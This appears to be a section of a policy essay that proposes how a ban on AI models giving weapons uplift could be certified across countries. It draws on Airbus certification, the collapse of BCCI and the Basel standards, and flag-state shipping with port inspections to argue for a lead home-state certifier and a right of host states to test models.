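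The Canadian company Bombardier designed the Airbus A220, but Airbus took control of the programme in 2018, and the aircraft is assembled in Quebec and Alabama. Canada is still the state of design because the organisation responsible for the design is still Canadian. On the same principle, Britain would certify Gemini if the responsible organisation were in London, whoever owned that organisation. Other authorities can do their own review before accepting an aircraft, as European regulators did with the 737 MAX.

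The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was even more scattered than Google DeepMind. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked largely from London. By the end, its majority owner was Abu Dhabi, and it operated in about 70 countries. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, had divided supervision between home and host states since 1975. But BCCI did very little business in Luxembourg, its formal home, and no supervisor effectively oversaw the whole group. For years, separate auditors checked the two main subsidiaries. BCCI was able to hide huge losses and widespread fraud until regulators in several countries closed it on 5 July 1991.

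The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with four minimum standards:

1. A capable home authority supervises the whole group.
2. Both the home and the host supervisor consent before a bank opens a foreign office.
3. The home supervisor can collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. A host that finds any of this missing can restrict the bank's business or keep it out.

The standards weren't legally binding, but governments also changed their laws. In December 1991 the United States began requiring foreign banks that opened there to be comprehensively supervised in their home countries. In 1995 the EU required a bank's head office to be in the same country as its registered office, so a bank could no longer register in Luxembourg and run itself from London.

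In shipping, the state whose flag a ship flies certifies that it is safe. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but doesn't define it, so an owner in Athens can register a ship in Liberia even if it never goes there. Registries earn fees from the ships they attract, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity.

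In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and a ship with repeated detentions can lose access to the region's ports. The authorities share inspection results, so a low-risk ship may go two or three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship is due about every six months. They also rank flag states by their ships' records, which gives owners a reason to avoid the worst registries.

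### A lead certifier at home and a right to test abroad

The banking rules adopted after BCCI collapsed are probably the best basis for a weapons-uplift ban. They make one state responsible for supervising a banking group that operates in many countries, and they give other states a remedy if that state supervises badly. The developer's home state is best placed to lead because it can compel the directors to produce records and in-house models, which no tester in a foreign market would see. It can also order the developer to fix the model itself rather than just the version sold in one country.

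The ban would have to define a developer's home state by where the company makes its decisions. Otherwise developers would seek out lenient certifiers, as shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules. One good test is the workplace of the people who control the model's weights and decide on its release. For Gemini this is probably the United States, since Alphabet's executives can overrule Google DeepMind's. Britain could reasonably object that much of the expertise is in London. If the two governments couldn't agree within 30 days, the ultimate parent company's state could become the lead certifier by default, so that each model had exactly one, named on a public list. A developer that moved would keep its old certifier until the new one had tested its models.

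The country with the data centre would only have to tell the lead certifier who was using its largest groups of chips, which might expose a model that the developer hadn't declared.

Host states would have the right to test any model available on their territory. For open-weight models, this right would have to apply before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

Testing by too many states could block compliant models, though. If ten host states test a compliant model independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Hosts should therefore share test results, as port inspectors do. A host that found a breach could immediately suspend the model on its own territory, but it would have to send its evidence to the lead certifier. An institute from a third country would then repeat the test within a fixed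 period.

Home states would also have to exempt these testers from export controls, or another order like June's could shut them out. Lutnick's second letter is a precedent, because it exempted selected organisations and their foreign employees.

Suspending a model would protect a host country's people less than banning a dangerous ship from its ports does, because a poisoner can use the model in Norland and carry the result across the border. Host testing would be useful mainly for giving other governments evidence they could use to press the home state. The US government would probably accept the lead role for American developers readily and resist foreign tests of their models, although it would want the same right to test Chinese models sold in the United States.
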